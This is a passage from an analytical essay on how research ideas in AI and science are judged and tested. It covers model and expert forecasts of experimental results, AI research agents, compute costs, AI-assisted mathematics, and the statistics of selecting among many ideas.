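| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 |

R² is the share of variation that the predictions and results have in common, which was about half for the best model. The square root of R² is the correlation between predictions and results, which gives Opus 5.5 a selection accuracy of 0.7. The slope is the average change in the prediction for each unit of change in the actual result.

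Prediction accuracy varied a lot between tasks. Opus 5.5's predictions had an R² of 0.94 on the task of spotting toxic comments but only 0.39 on the dog-breed task. In the dog-breed contest, GPT-6 Astra had proposed a much stronger penalty on large parameter values, which was meant to make the score worse. Opus 5.5 predicted that the change would worsen the score by 1.29 standard deviations, but the score improved by 1.00.

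All five models underestimated large effects. When an idea improved the score by 2 standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of about 1.2 on average and Kimi K3 about 0.5. This is partly sensible, because an uncertain forecaster should stay close to the average and will therefore underestimate extreme cases. Dividing R² by the slope gives the average real change for each unit of predicted change, which for Opus 5.5 is 0.49 / 0.61, or about 0.8. By that measure, its predictions were slightly too bold. Either way, the biggest successes, which a laboratory most wants to find, stood out less in advance than they should have.

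Judging ideas was easier in this experiment than in real research in several ways. Half of the ideas were meant to do harm, so good and bad ideas were probably further apart than in a laboratory's list of proposals, nearly all of which somebody expects to help. The models could also see the finished code, which a high-level idea doesn't come with, and the three strongest models did worse without it. The tasks were tiny compared with training a language model. On the other hand, Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so luck affected the results, and even a perfect judge would have had an R² below 1.

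The predictors also had no history of earlier experiments to learn from. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), which Bansal's team cite, found that records of past experiments improve forecasts of this kind. A laboratory that keeps records of its failed experiments may therefore judge new ideas better than anyone who has only read the papers.

The trained systems and the best current models clearly beat chance, then, though the evidence for human experts is much weaker. None of them comes close to replacing an experiment. Getting the direction right 82% of the time sounds impressive, but only because good and bad ideas were about equally common. Suppose that 1 idea in 10 works, as the low hit rates for published ideas make plausible, and that a judge is right about 82% of the good ideas and 82% of the bad ones. The chance that an idea works, given that the judge approves of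 it, is then

(0.1 × 0.82) / (0.1 × 0.82 + 0.9 × 0.18) ≈ 34%

This is useful, since it is more than three times better than picking at random, but two thirds of the approved ideas would still fail. A single experiment can also be wrong, but a researcher can reduce the error by repeating it with other seeds. In Wen's study, asking five experts instead of one didn't reduce the error in their judgments.

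### Choosing a direction and changing it

Good forecasts don't guarantee good choices. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) treats the two as separate skills, because choosing a direction depends on the state of a particular project. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, tested both. Six models read seven recent papers, proposed 415 small follow-up experiments, forecast whether each would succeed and ranked them. Another AI agent then attempted them all. The forecasts were more accurate than assuming the average success rate for every experiment. But the study didn't show that the models' top-ranked experiments were better than the ones they had proposed first.

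When a research question has no fixed score to aim at, as is often the case, judgement matters throughout the project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had written but not yet published. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given an unfamiliar kind of data. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate computing budget. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if for a leading conference.

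The agents did all the engineering, surveyed the literature, repaired broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses were also good, and the original authors said the hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. Yet the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents went wrong between forming their first hypotheses and writing the final paper. They started with their most ambitious ideas, tested them on small datasets they had picked by hand or made up, and dropped them when the results were poor. These were weak tests of hasty versions, so the poor results were little evidence against the ideas. In the project on tables, the agent tried six approaches in 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it tried no others and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, a conclusion that one of the original authors called "a huge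 leap".

The agent working on personas stopped exploring for the opposite reason. It had planned to spend about 42 hours comparing three methods, but the first gave some encouraging results, and within five hours the agent had stopped looking at the other two. David Africa, who graded its paper, observed that its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

Both agents could ask AI reviewers for comments, and their own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The reviews mentioned many of the faults that the human authors later found, including the hand-picked data, but listed them alongside lots of minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and making weaker claims. Neither started again with a new approach, although more than half of the money for using the model was unspent at the end. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with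 GPT-5.6 Sol, that agent used somewhat better data and spent its money too fast instead of too slowly, but most of the other problems came back.

The study covered only two research questions, and newer models have come out since. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The agents had to produce a paper whatever happened, which may have pushed them towards writing up a negative result. Kirgis's team disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become stuck on their first conclusions. Still, both projects began with ideas that experts thought reasonable, and this was not enough to make them succeed.

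### Judgement inside the leading laboratories

None of these studies measured how well researchers at the leading AI companies judge ideas for their own large models. TasteVal comes closest, with 24 human experts who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA. Each worked on one of eight research tasks by describing experiments to an AI agent, which wrote the code and reported the results. This setup separates the choice of experiments from programming skill. Language models attempted the same tasks under the same conditions.

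Opus 5.5 did better than the experts. The best human attempt needed about 2.3 times as much computing to reach the same result (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37). Opus 5.5 saw the outcome of each experiment before designing the next, so its advantage may lie in choosing and learning from experiments rather than in predicting results. Jaffe and Sherburn tested prediction directly by asking models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models' accuracy was only about halfway between that of assuming the last score would repeat and that of the best forecast random variation allows.

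The tasks also came with a clear score and quick feedback, which the agents in Kirgis's study didn't have. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the performance of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. The problems were fixed in advance, so TasteVal doesn't test whether anyone can choose a problem worth solving. Every experiment ran on a single chip, whereas a leading laboratory's most important decisions concern training runs on many thousands of chips.

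Researchers at such laboratories see the results of many unpublished experiments, including failures. If people learn taste from results, these researchers could be far better judges of ideas than the experts in Wen's study, who had mostly learned from papers and smaller projects. Gao's exception for ideas backed by someone highly respected makes most sense if they are better judges. But no public study has compared their forecasts with the results of their own laboratories' experiments, so outsiders can't tell how far their judgement justifies that respect.

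## What it costs to test an idea, and what follows when the cost falls

Nobody can reliably pick out good ideas by reading them, so researchers have to run experiments. The cost depends on how sure they want to be. A few dollars of computing may show that an idea isn't hopeless, but a laboratory may have to spend millions to be sure enough to use it in its next large model.

### From a sentence to a trusted result

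Testing an idea starts with writing code. "Give the model a long-term memory" does not specify what the model should store, when it should store it or how it should find it again, so whoever writes the program discovers these gaps and has to invent most of the method. The main cost at this stage is skilled labor. The researchers whom Si and colleagues recruited spent an average of 103 hours on each project, even though they started from a full proposal. At an assumed $100 an hour, that comes to about $10,000 per project.

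Then the programmer has to find the bugs. If a bug leaves the new component disconnected from the rest of the model, a good idea will seem to do nothing. A bug can also make a bad idea look good. For example, if it gives a language model access to the word it is supposed to predict, the loss will be misleadingly low. Programmers catch such bugs by running the code on tiny examples with known answers, and by distrusting any gain that looks too large.

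Small training runs come next. Training a model takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For the smaller models that Zhao and colleagues trained, with 1.2 billion parameters and 23 billion tokens, that is about 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for the research group Epoch AI, turn operations into money like this:

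cost = operations / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip could do per second under ideal conditions (9.89 × 10¹⁴ for Nvidia's H800), and utilisation is the share of that speed a training run achieves. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% utilisation for ordinary training and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. At 35% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, the formula gives 133 chip-hours and a cost of $266 for the run. Zhao and colleagues used eight chips for about 16 hours, or about 128 chip-hours, which is close to the estimate.

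One run of this size catches ideas that make training collapse or make the model much worse. Small gains take more runs, because the researcher has to tell them apart from the noise floor. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of d at the usual 5% threshold, the number of runs needed for each version is about

n = 15.7 × (s / d)²

where s is the noise floor, which was 0.208 points in Zhao and colleagues' tests. A gain of half a point therefore takes 3 runs with the idea and 3 without, a gain of 0.2 takes 17 of each, and a gain of 0.1 takes 68 of each, which would cost about $35,000. Halving the gain quadruples the bill.

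Tuning both the new method and the baseline guards against the weak baselines that made several new optimizers look twice as fast as AdamW. If a method has six important settings and the researcher tries five values of each, one setting at a time, the new method needs 30 runs and the baseline another 30, which cost about $15,000 at this size. Even these runs may miss the best combination, because changing one setting may shift the best value of another. Researchers save money by tuning on smaller models. They usually shrink the training text along with the model, so a model with a tenth of the parameters costs about a hundredth as much to train, and the 60 runs cost roughly $150. However, the best settings for a small model may not suit a large one.

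By the same arithmetic, a model with 100 times the parameters, trained on 100 times the text, takes 10,000 times the computing. Larger runs reveal which ideas have gains that fade with size and which stop working altogether, as HybridNorm did at 3 billion parameters. A sensible laboratory works up to these runs, testing an idea with perhaps a thousandth, then a hundredth, then a tenth of the computing of a full run, and stopping as soon as the idea fails. Testing an idea through all three stages still takes about 11% of the computing of a full run, and running the baseline for comparison takes as much again.

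| Test | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| One five-minute autoresearch run on a single chip | 0.08 | $0.17 |
| 700 such runs | 58 | $117 |
| One run at 1.2 billion parameters | 128 | $256 |
| Three runs with an idea and three without | 768 | $1,536 |
| One run with an idea and one without, at 120 billion parameters | 2.6 million | $5.1 million |

Finally, the idea has to work with the rest of the system. A leading model already contains many improvements, and a new one may fix a weakness that an earlier one already fixed, or need internal signals in a form that another part of the code no longer provides. When Zhao and colleagues combined QK-Norm with Selective Attention at 3 billion parameters, the model gained 1.18 points, less than half the 2.46-point sum of the separate gains. Twenty changes can form 190 pairs and more than a million larger combinations. Nobody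 can test them all, so Karpathy tested his agent's 20 changes as one package.

Finding a working idea costs more than a single test because some ideas fail. If 1 idea in 10 works, each success takes ten tests on average, so computing costs about $15,000 per working idea at 1.2 billion parameters and $51 million at 120 billion.

### What AI companies spend

Company accounts show roughly how much computing is used before the final training run, the one that directly produces a released model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about 10% of it went to final training runs.

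The $5 billion comes from press reports about documents OpenAI showed to investors. These listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the latter spread over "multiple years" for accounting purposes. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion of research spending in 2024. If OpenAI had spread the cost over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share for final runs 8%. If it hadn't spread the cost at all, the share would be 12%. The documents dated from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections.

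GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the other side of the ratio. Epoch AI estimated, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, that it was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days. The geometric means of those ranges give about 185 million chip-hours, or $370 million at $2 per chip-hour. Zhao and colleagues could have trained their 1.2-billion-parameter model more than a million times for the same money.

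Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed what they spent on computing for research and development when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu used those figures to make the same estimate for each company.

| Company | Period of spending | Computing for research and development | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
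| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Companies pay for computing some months before they release the resulting model, so Denain and Wu matched each period of spending with the models released in a period starting one quarter later. They estimated how many operations it took to train each model, converted that number into dollars with the formula above, and repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different plausible values for utilisation, price and any missing figures.

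MiniMax's share depends heavily on a single model, the video generator Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models the share falls to 12.2%, but that is too low because the total still includes MiniMax's spending on Hailuo experiments. Z.ai's total leaves out hardware it owns, so its true share is probably a little lower than 12.3%. Denain and Wu also give two different ranges for utilisation during reinforcement learning, 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix, and the choice between them could change the estimated cost of that part of training two- or threefold. None of this seems likely to raise a company's share above half.

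Only part of the remaining 77–90% goes to testing ideas. It also covers generating artificial training data, basic research and training models that the companies never release. Some experiments only measure how a design the company has already chosen behaves at larger sizes. Experiments also waste more chip time than final runs do, because chips sit idle while researchers wait for results, restart failed jobs or look for bugs, so their share of the spending is larger than their share of the useful calculation. No public figure separates the cost of testing ideas from these other costs.

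Denain and Wu infer that if most of the spending goes to exploration, a competitor who learns what worked could repeat the result for a fraction of the original cost. A follower who needed no experiments could have matched OpenAI's 2024 models for about a tenth of what OpenAI spent, and one who needed half as much exploration as OpenAI would have paid 55%. The saving would come from knowing which ideas are correct, since the follower could have read a list of plausible ideas for free.

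If the inference is right, companies behind the leaders should put a larger share of their computing into final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. Denain and Wu say three uncertain data points are too few to settle the question, and they are surely right. Still, Z.ai's 12.3% share suggests that followers may have a lot to find out for themselves.

### What an untested idea is worth to a reader

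A reader who comes across an untested idea has to decide whether to try it. Let p be the chance that it works, V what it would be worth to that reader if it did, and c the cost of finding out. The idea is then worth

max(0, p × V − c)

to the reader, who can always ignore it if the test would cost more than it promises.

Suppose an idea has a 5% chance of working and would be worth $100,000 if it did, so p × V is $5,000. If a skilled person needs 103 hours to implement it and the six small runs cost $1,536, the test costs nearly $12,000 and isn't worth running. But an agent may be able to write the code. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, or $50 per million. If the agent needs a million output tokens, the test costs about $1,600, ignoring the charge for input, and the reader's expected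 gain from running it is about $3,400.

The formula leaves out competition from other ideas. A reader who can run 100 tests and already has 1,000 equally promising ideas gains almost nothing from one more. Agents that write code cheaply can also propose ideas cheaply, so a stranger's post competes with ideas from the reader's own agents. Cheaper tests make posted ideas more valuable mainly when readers can test their whole backlog, or when the posted idea is better than most of the ideas in it.

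### Mathematics

Testing an idea in mathematics already takes much less expert work than it once did. Finding out whether an idea for a proof succeeded used to take experts months or years. AI systems can now do much of that work, and a program called Lean can check a proof written in its formal language. The result of that check has no random variation, so one run is enough.

In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a flow that starts smooth can reach infinite speed in finite time. OpenAI proved that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

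According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company's researchers began the effort on 1 September, when they heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems. They set groups of AI agents to work on all the open ones and on some easier problems. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. The researchers then moved agents over to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler solution, and occasionally passed each group's most useful findings to the others. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once and produced a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. The Lean version took another 17 hours.

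The rumours about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, were partly wrong. The two had used AI models to solve a version of the Euler problem, but had not solved Navier–Stokes. The rumours, as OpenAI describes them, also didn't contain a method, but the suggestion that such problems were now within reach was enough to start a very large effort. OpenAI also had a new and much stronger model to test, so it might well have worked on the same problems a few weeks later without any rumour.

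The approach had been public for years. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that both teams relied heavily on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who build a singularity by combining an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions. By 2023 they had made this work for the Euler equations with a rough outside force, but the prize problem required a smooth one. Closing that gap by hand was hard, and most specialists were following a different approach based on computer simulation. Once AI could do the detailed work, the two teams closed the gap within weeks of each other.

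In a thread on the day of OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) wrote that identifying a promising problem is now the "scarce and precious resource". Even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a mass of AI effort, which may solve it before the original project reaches its potential. Tao fears that mathematicians will therefore stop sharing promising directions, which would reverse centuries of open science.

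Tao means that worthwhile problems are scarce. Anyone can invent a problem, such as finding some very distant digit of pi, but almost all of them are too easy, too hard or unconnected to anything else. Tao compares this to a country that runs short of drinking water while surrounded by ocean. When a respected mathematician reveals a choice of problem, others learn which of the endless possibilities that mathematician thinks deserves attention. That judgement becomes more useful to them as the rest of the work gets easier.

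"Cheap" is relative here. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated that the computing cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine, and the model wasn't available outside the company. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, worries that access to expensive computing will decide who can do leading research. Baker also has notebooks with dozens of open problems that the public models can't solve. So for now, many readers of a hard mathematical idea can't act on it, but a few organisations can within days.

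AI proofs are also not always correct. OpenAI released more than 700 papers in October, and Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, complains that they are very badly written and that some are wrong. The papers also made little progress on the general problems of the Langlands program, a large web of conjectures connecting number theory with other fields. Even after Lean has verified a proof, a person has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended.

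### Losing credit and doing harm

Some mathematicians are already becoming more guarded. In *Open problems, open mathematics*, Auffinger (2026) suspects that mathematicians could share ideas openly partly because proving a result took enormous effort even with a full outline. Some colleagues have told Auffinger they will stop posting papers on the main public preprint server, and trainees are rushing papers out in case someone else quickly carries out a strategy from their earlier work. Auffinger has started advising students to be extra careful about sharing unfinished work. These are one mathematician's observations over a few weeks, but they match Tao's prediction.

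These researchers mostly fear losing priority, the credit for being first. Buckmaster (2026) argues in *Mathematics is a subject for the young* that the profession has a duty to protect the ideas of graduate students and postdocs and to recognise their contributions. The loss can be serious for someone without a permanent job. But it is not a disaster for the world if a company finishes a student's proof a month early, because the theorem is then available sooner.

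Mathematics as a whole can lose something too. Baker quotes Tao's argument that mathematicians set problems largely because trying to solve them leads to new insights, so an early solution by AI alone, especially one that hides how it was found, can do more harm than good. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) presents a declaration in which 25 Fields Medal winners make a similar complaint about AI companies using famous problems as benchmarks. This loss is real and goes beyond anyone's career, but what it harms is still a field of study.

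Leake has a different worry about AI research, which is that a capabilities idea could help someone build a dangerous system sooner. That would do harm no matter who got the credit. An alignment researcher who doesn't care about credit could post such an idea, lose nothing personally and still make the world less safe. A researcher whose rival publishes the same method a week earlier may lose all the credit, while hardly anything else changes. So although mathematicians' new caution is good evidence that other people can act on shared ideas faster, it doesn't show that sharing them is dangerous.

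The remedies differ as well. Auffinger points to the Human Genome Project, whose Bermuda Principles called for the rapid public release of DNA sequence data. The later Fort Lauderdale Agreement was meant to ensure that the people who produced the data got proper recognition. Rules like these can let researchers share their work without hurting their careers, but they would not reduce the harm from a dangerous idea and would probably help it spread.

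### Backlogs in the laboratory sciences

Outside mathematics, ideas have often become easier to produce without becoming easier to test. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed more than 600 scientists and analysed about 15 million interactions with Google's AI model Gemini. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research.

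Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 41% of the 637 scientists also said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages such as physical experiments and data collection. A model can predict a protein's function in minutes, but then somebody has to make the protein and test it in a living system.

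Of the scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the time they save on checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours, a quarter is 1 hour 45 minutes.

The survey measures what scientists think has happened to them, and it recruited them through online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented. A backlog could also grow for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a cut in laboratory funding. Although 41% is a minority, it is about what one would expect if AI has made hypotheses easier to produce faster than it has made experiments easier to run. For a laboratory with a long backlog, another plausible hypothesis is worth very little, as Gao says of ideas about AI. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question that AI agents raise for science funders and policymakers.

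### Why AI research is only partly like mathematics

AI research doesn't have to wait for living cells, which is how autoresearch could run 700 experiments in two days. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) notes that OpenAI has reported a record number of experiments per active experimenter, but that each simulation and model call still takes time, energy and computing.

The savings are largest when labour makes up most of the cost. In the example above, replacing a skilled person with an agent cut the cost of a small test by almost 90%. In a comparison of two models with 120 billion parameters, which takes $5.1 million of computing, the same replacement saves about 0.2%. Agents can also reduce computing costs by writing faster code or stopping hopeless runs early, but they can't make a large training run cost as little as a small one.

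Roughly $4.5 billion of OpenAI's 2024 budget didn't go to final runs. If OpenAI had spent all of that on testing ideas, it could have paid for nearly 3 million of the six-run comparisons at 1.2 billion parameters, about 880 of the comparisons at 120 billion, or 12 training runs as large as GPT-4.5's. A laboratory of that size can therefore run a small test of almost any idea it hears about, but it has to be very selective about which ideas it tests at large scale.

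A small test also settles less than a proof does, because a gain in a small model may vanish in a large one. An outsider who tests a posted idea with an agent and a few thousand dollars will therefore probably get a somewhat better guess about whether it works at scale. That guess may be valuable to a laboratory deciding where to spend $5 million, but the laboratory would still have to spend the money to find out whether the guess is right.

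Some ideas about AI are more like mathematics, because people can test them without training a model. For example, anyone with access to a finished model can immediately try a better way of prompting it at full size. Another example is a faster way of doing the same calculation on a chip, the kind of trick Chan would rather people didn't publish. A programmer can run the old and new code side by side, confirm that the outputs match and time both. If the new code is faster at the sizes a large model uses, it will usually be faster in that model too. Anyone with one suitable chip and a good coding agent could check in an afternoon whether a stranger's suggestion of this kind is right.

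## What better judgement is worth compared with more ideas

A laboratory that can't test every idea can improve its next choice by adding ideas to its list or by choosing better from the list it has. Gao's claim implies that choosing better is worth much more. Simple statistics show this is true for a long list of ordinary ideas, but not for a short list or one in which a few ideas are worth far more than the rest.

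### Picking the best of many ideas

Suppose a laboratory has N ideas whose quality follows a normal distribution, so most are close to average and a few are much better or worse. A judge rates every idea, and the laboratory picks the one with the highest rating.

With a perfect judge, the laboratory gets the best idea on the list. The best of N ideas is on average m(N) standard deviations above the mean, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives m(10) = 1.54 and m(100) = 2.51. This number grows slowly because the 101st idea has only a 1 in 101 chance of being the best so far, and when it is, it is usually only slightly better than the previous best.

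Real judges make mistakes. Skufca and ben-Avraham (2015), in *Sampling with Costs*, worked out how much the mistakes cost, using a university hiring committee as their example. They treat each rating as the true quality plus a random error. If quality has a standard deviation of σ and the errors have a standard deviation of b, the ratings have a standard deviation of √(σ² + b²). The correlation between ratings and quality, which is the judge's selection accuracy, is then

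r = σ / √(σ² + b²)

A high rating is partly luck. Ideas that the judge rates w above average are really only r² × w above average, which for r = 0.7 is about half. The highest of N ratings is on average m(N) × √(σ² + b²) above the mean rating, or m(N) × σ / r. Multiplying that by r² gives the expected quality of the judge's top choice, compared with an average idea:

gain = r × m(N) × σ

So a judge with an accuracy of 0.7 gets 70% of what a perfect judge would get from the same list. Psychologists have long known this. *A new coefficient* (Brogden, 1949) refers to a 1946 proof that a correlation directly measures how efficient a selection is, provided that ratings and outcomes have similarly shaped distributions and are linearly related.

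The table shows the gain in standard deviations of quality.

| Ideas on the list | Perfect judge | r = 0.7 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.08 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.76 | 1.25 | 0.90 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 1.92 | 1.37 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.27 | 1.62 | 1.17 |

Doubling a list of 100 ideas adds less than 10% to the gain, whichever judge chooses from it, while raising the judge's r from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 40%.

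Bansal and colleagues use the same formula to interpret their forecasting results. Claude Opus 5.5, the best forecaster they tested, had an r of 0.7, and Kimi K3, the worst, had an r of 0.36. A judge as accurate as Opus 5.5 gains 1.08 standard deviations by choosing from 10 ideas, while one as accurate as Kimi K3 would need about 430 ideas to gain as much. This comparison is calculated from the formula. Nobody had the two models choose from real lists and compared their choices.

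### Short lists and bad averages

Accuracy matters less when there are few ideas to choose from. With two ideas, one more is worth more than raising r from 0.5 to 0.7, so a student with two thesis ideas should probably look for a third. With 10 ideas, it takes about 30 more to match that improvement, and with 100 ideas it takes roughly 2,600 more. *Common Selection Scenarios* calls the number of candidates the most critical variable in a typical selection, unless accuracy is low or the number is already large. Gao's conclusion about judgement therefore depends on Gao's observation that there are too many ideas.

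The gain in the formula is also only a gain over the average idea, and the average idea may be bad. *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* names four things that determine how good a group's best ideas are: the average quality, the number of ideas, how much they vary, and how well the group can tell good from bad. With μ as the average quality, the same four appear in

expected quality of the choice = μ + r × m(N) × σ

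If quality follows a bell curve and only 1 idea in 10 improves the model, the average idea must be 1.28 standard deviations worse than changing nothing. A judge with an accuracy of 0.7 must then choose from at least 19 ideas for its top choice to be better, on average, than no change. A judge with an accuracy of 0.36 needs more than 3,000. In practice the laboratory would test the choice and drop it if it failed, so a bad choice would waste a test without making the model worse, but the weaker judge would waste many tests.

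Better judgement also makes additional ideas more valuable. Going from 10 ideas to 100 adds 0.68 standard deviations for the judge with r = 0.7 and about half that for the judge with r = 0.36, while somebody who chooses at random gains nothing. Skufca and ben-Avraham make the related point that if examining 10 candidates was worthwhile and the cost of examining each one falls to a tenth, examining about 70 becomes worthwhile, although the gain rises only from 1.54 to 2.38 standard deviations.

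A leading laboratory probably gains less from an idea in a stranger's post than an amateur does. It presumably has good judges, but it probably also has a long list of ideas already. In this model, one more typical idea adds about 0.0002 standard deviations for a judge with r = 0.7 who already has 1,000 ideas. It adds about 0.017, over 80 times as much, for an amateur with r = 0.36 who has 10.

### How far to trust a reported success

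If somebody has already tested an idea, a judge can use the result instead of relying on the proposal. But tests can be wrong too, and how much a judge should trust a reported success depends on what share of the tested ideas were good.

Let h be the hit rate. If a test detects 80% of real improvements and wrongly passes 5% of useless ideas, Bayes' rule gives the chance that an idea which passed is really an improvement:

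P(real | passed) = (h × 0.80) / (h × 0.80 + (1 − h) × 0.05)

With a hit rate of 10%, the chance that a success is real is 0.64. *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* (Colquhoun, 2014) explains the same example by counting. Out of 1,000 ideas, 100 work and 80 of those pass. The other 900 don't work, but 45 of them pass anyway. So 45 of the 125 successes, or 36%, are false, even though the test is wrong about only 5% of useless ideas. With a hit rate of 3%, as in autoresearch's two-day search, the chance that a success is real falls to 0.33.

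Those figures apply only if the tests are honest and careful. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) adds a term for bias, meaning faults in design, analysis or reporting that make an idea succeed when it should have failed. If bias turns 10% of the failures into successes, the 1,000 ideas produce 82 true successes and about 131 false ones, and the chance that a success is real drops from 64% to 39%. A badly tuned baseline, like the ones that made new optimizers look twice as fast as AdamW, introduces this kind of bias.

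Ioannidis also considers what happens when many teams test the same idea. Suppose ten teams independently try each idea, without bias, and readers hear only that at least one of them succeeded. Nearly all of the 100 good ideas will have at least one success, but so will about 361 of the 900 useless ones. An idea with a reported success then has only a 22% chance of working. A popular idea can therefore get an encouraging result just because many people have tried it.

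Repeating the test removes most of the false positives. If the laboratory tests the 125 successes again, 64 of the 80 good ideas pass a second time, compared with about 2 of the 45 useless ones, so about 97% of the ideas that pass twice are good. The second test has to be independent, because a team that copies the first team's code and badly tuned baseline will probably copy the mistake too.

Good judgement before the test helps as well. The judge who was right about 82% of ideas raised the hit rate from 10% to about 34%. If the laboratory tests only the ideas that this judge approves, 89% of its successes are real instead of 64%, as long as the judge and the test don't make the same mistakes. But the judge also rejects 18% of the good ideas, and nobody finds out which ones.

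Even when an idea works, the first report of its success tends to overstate the improvement. In Colquhoun's simulations, tests that detected 78% of real effects overstated the size of those they detected by 14% on average, because effects that happened to look large were more likely to be detected. The overstatement is larger in smaller tests.

### Weitzman's abundance of ideas

Economists and drug researchers made similar arguments long before Gao did. In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) proposed a model of economic growth in which new ideas come from combining old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* explains the model with Weitzman's own example of Thomas Edison, who combined thousands of materials with the rest of the light bulb in search of a filament. Each combination takes research effort and, with luck, produces something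 new that can go into further combinations.

A thousand ideas can form 499,500 pairs, and each pair that works becomes a new idea that can be paired with each of the original thousand. Weitzman concludes that growth is ultimately limited less by people's ability to produce new ideas than by their ability to turn the many potential ones into usable form.

Most combinations are presumably bad. When the economist George Akerlof heard about these calculations, he is said to have remarked that most of the combinations must be like "chicken ice cream" (Jones, 2022, *Recipes and Economic Growth*). Jones found it disappointing that the huge number of combinations plays so little part in Weitzman's results, and built a model in which it matters more. But in that model too, research consists of evaluating recipes to learn how productive they are, and a recipe that nobody has evaluated contributes nothing.

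Both are theories about whole economies, and they assume that ideas are plentiful without showing it. Weitzman's point also differs somewhat from Gao's, because processing an idea into usable form includes developing it, which takes work even when everybody knows it will succeed. Telling Edison which filament to use would have saved him the search but not the work of building a reliable lamp.

### Faster screening and worse predictions in drug discovery

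*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) comes much closer to Gao's argument. It tries to explain why the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose almost 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, while the tools for finding drugs improved enormously. For example, new methods in the 1980s and 1990s let each chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules per year.

Their explanation concerns what they call predictive validity, the correlation between how well a candidate does in a screening test and how well it later does in patients. This is selection accuracy when a laboratory test is used to select. In their mathematical model, companies screen many candidates, very few of which would ever succeed, and take only those with the highest scores. Over much of the range they examined, raising the correlation by 0.1 increased the share of chosen candidates that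 succeed more than screening ten times as many did. When the correlation was very low, screening many more hardly helped.

They also compared one accurate test with several weaker ones in a row, when a tenth of the candidates are good. A company using one test with a correlation of 0.9 has to screen 14 candidates for each good one it finds. With three tests, each with a correlation of 0.6, it has to screen 70, and a larger share of those it selects are bad.

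Scannell and Bosley suggest that the most predictive tests become redundant because they lead to cures, after which researchers move on to diseases that have no good tests. The average validity of the tests in use then falls, which can cancel out huge gains in speed. Their model shows that a modest fall in validity could have this effect, but they didn't measure such a fall, so this explanation is a hypothesis. They also say that researchers can at best make an educated guess at a test's validity.

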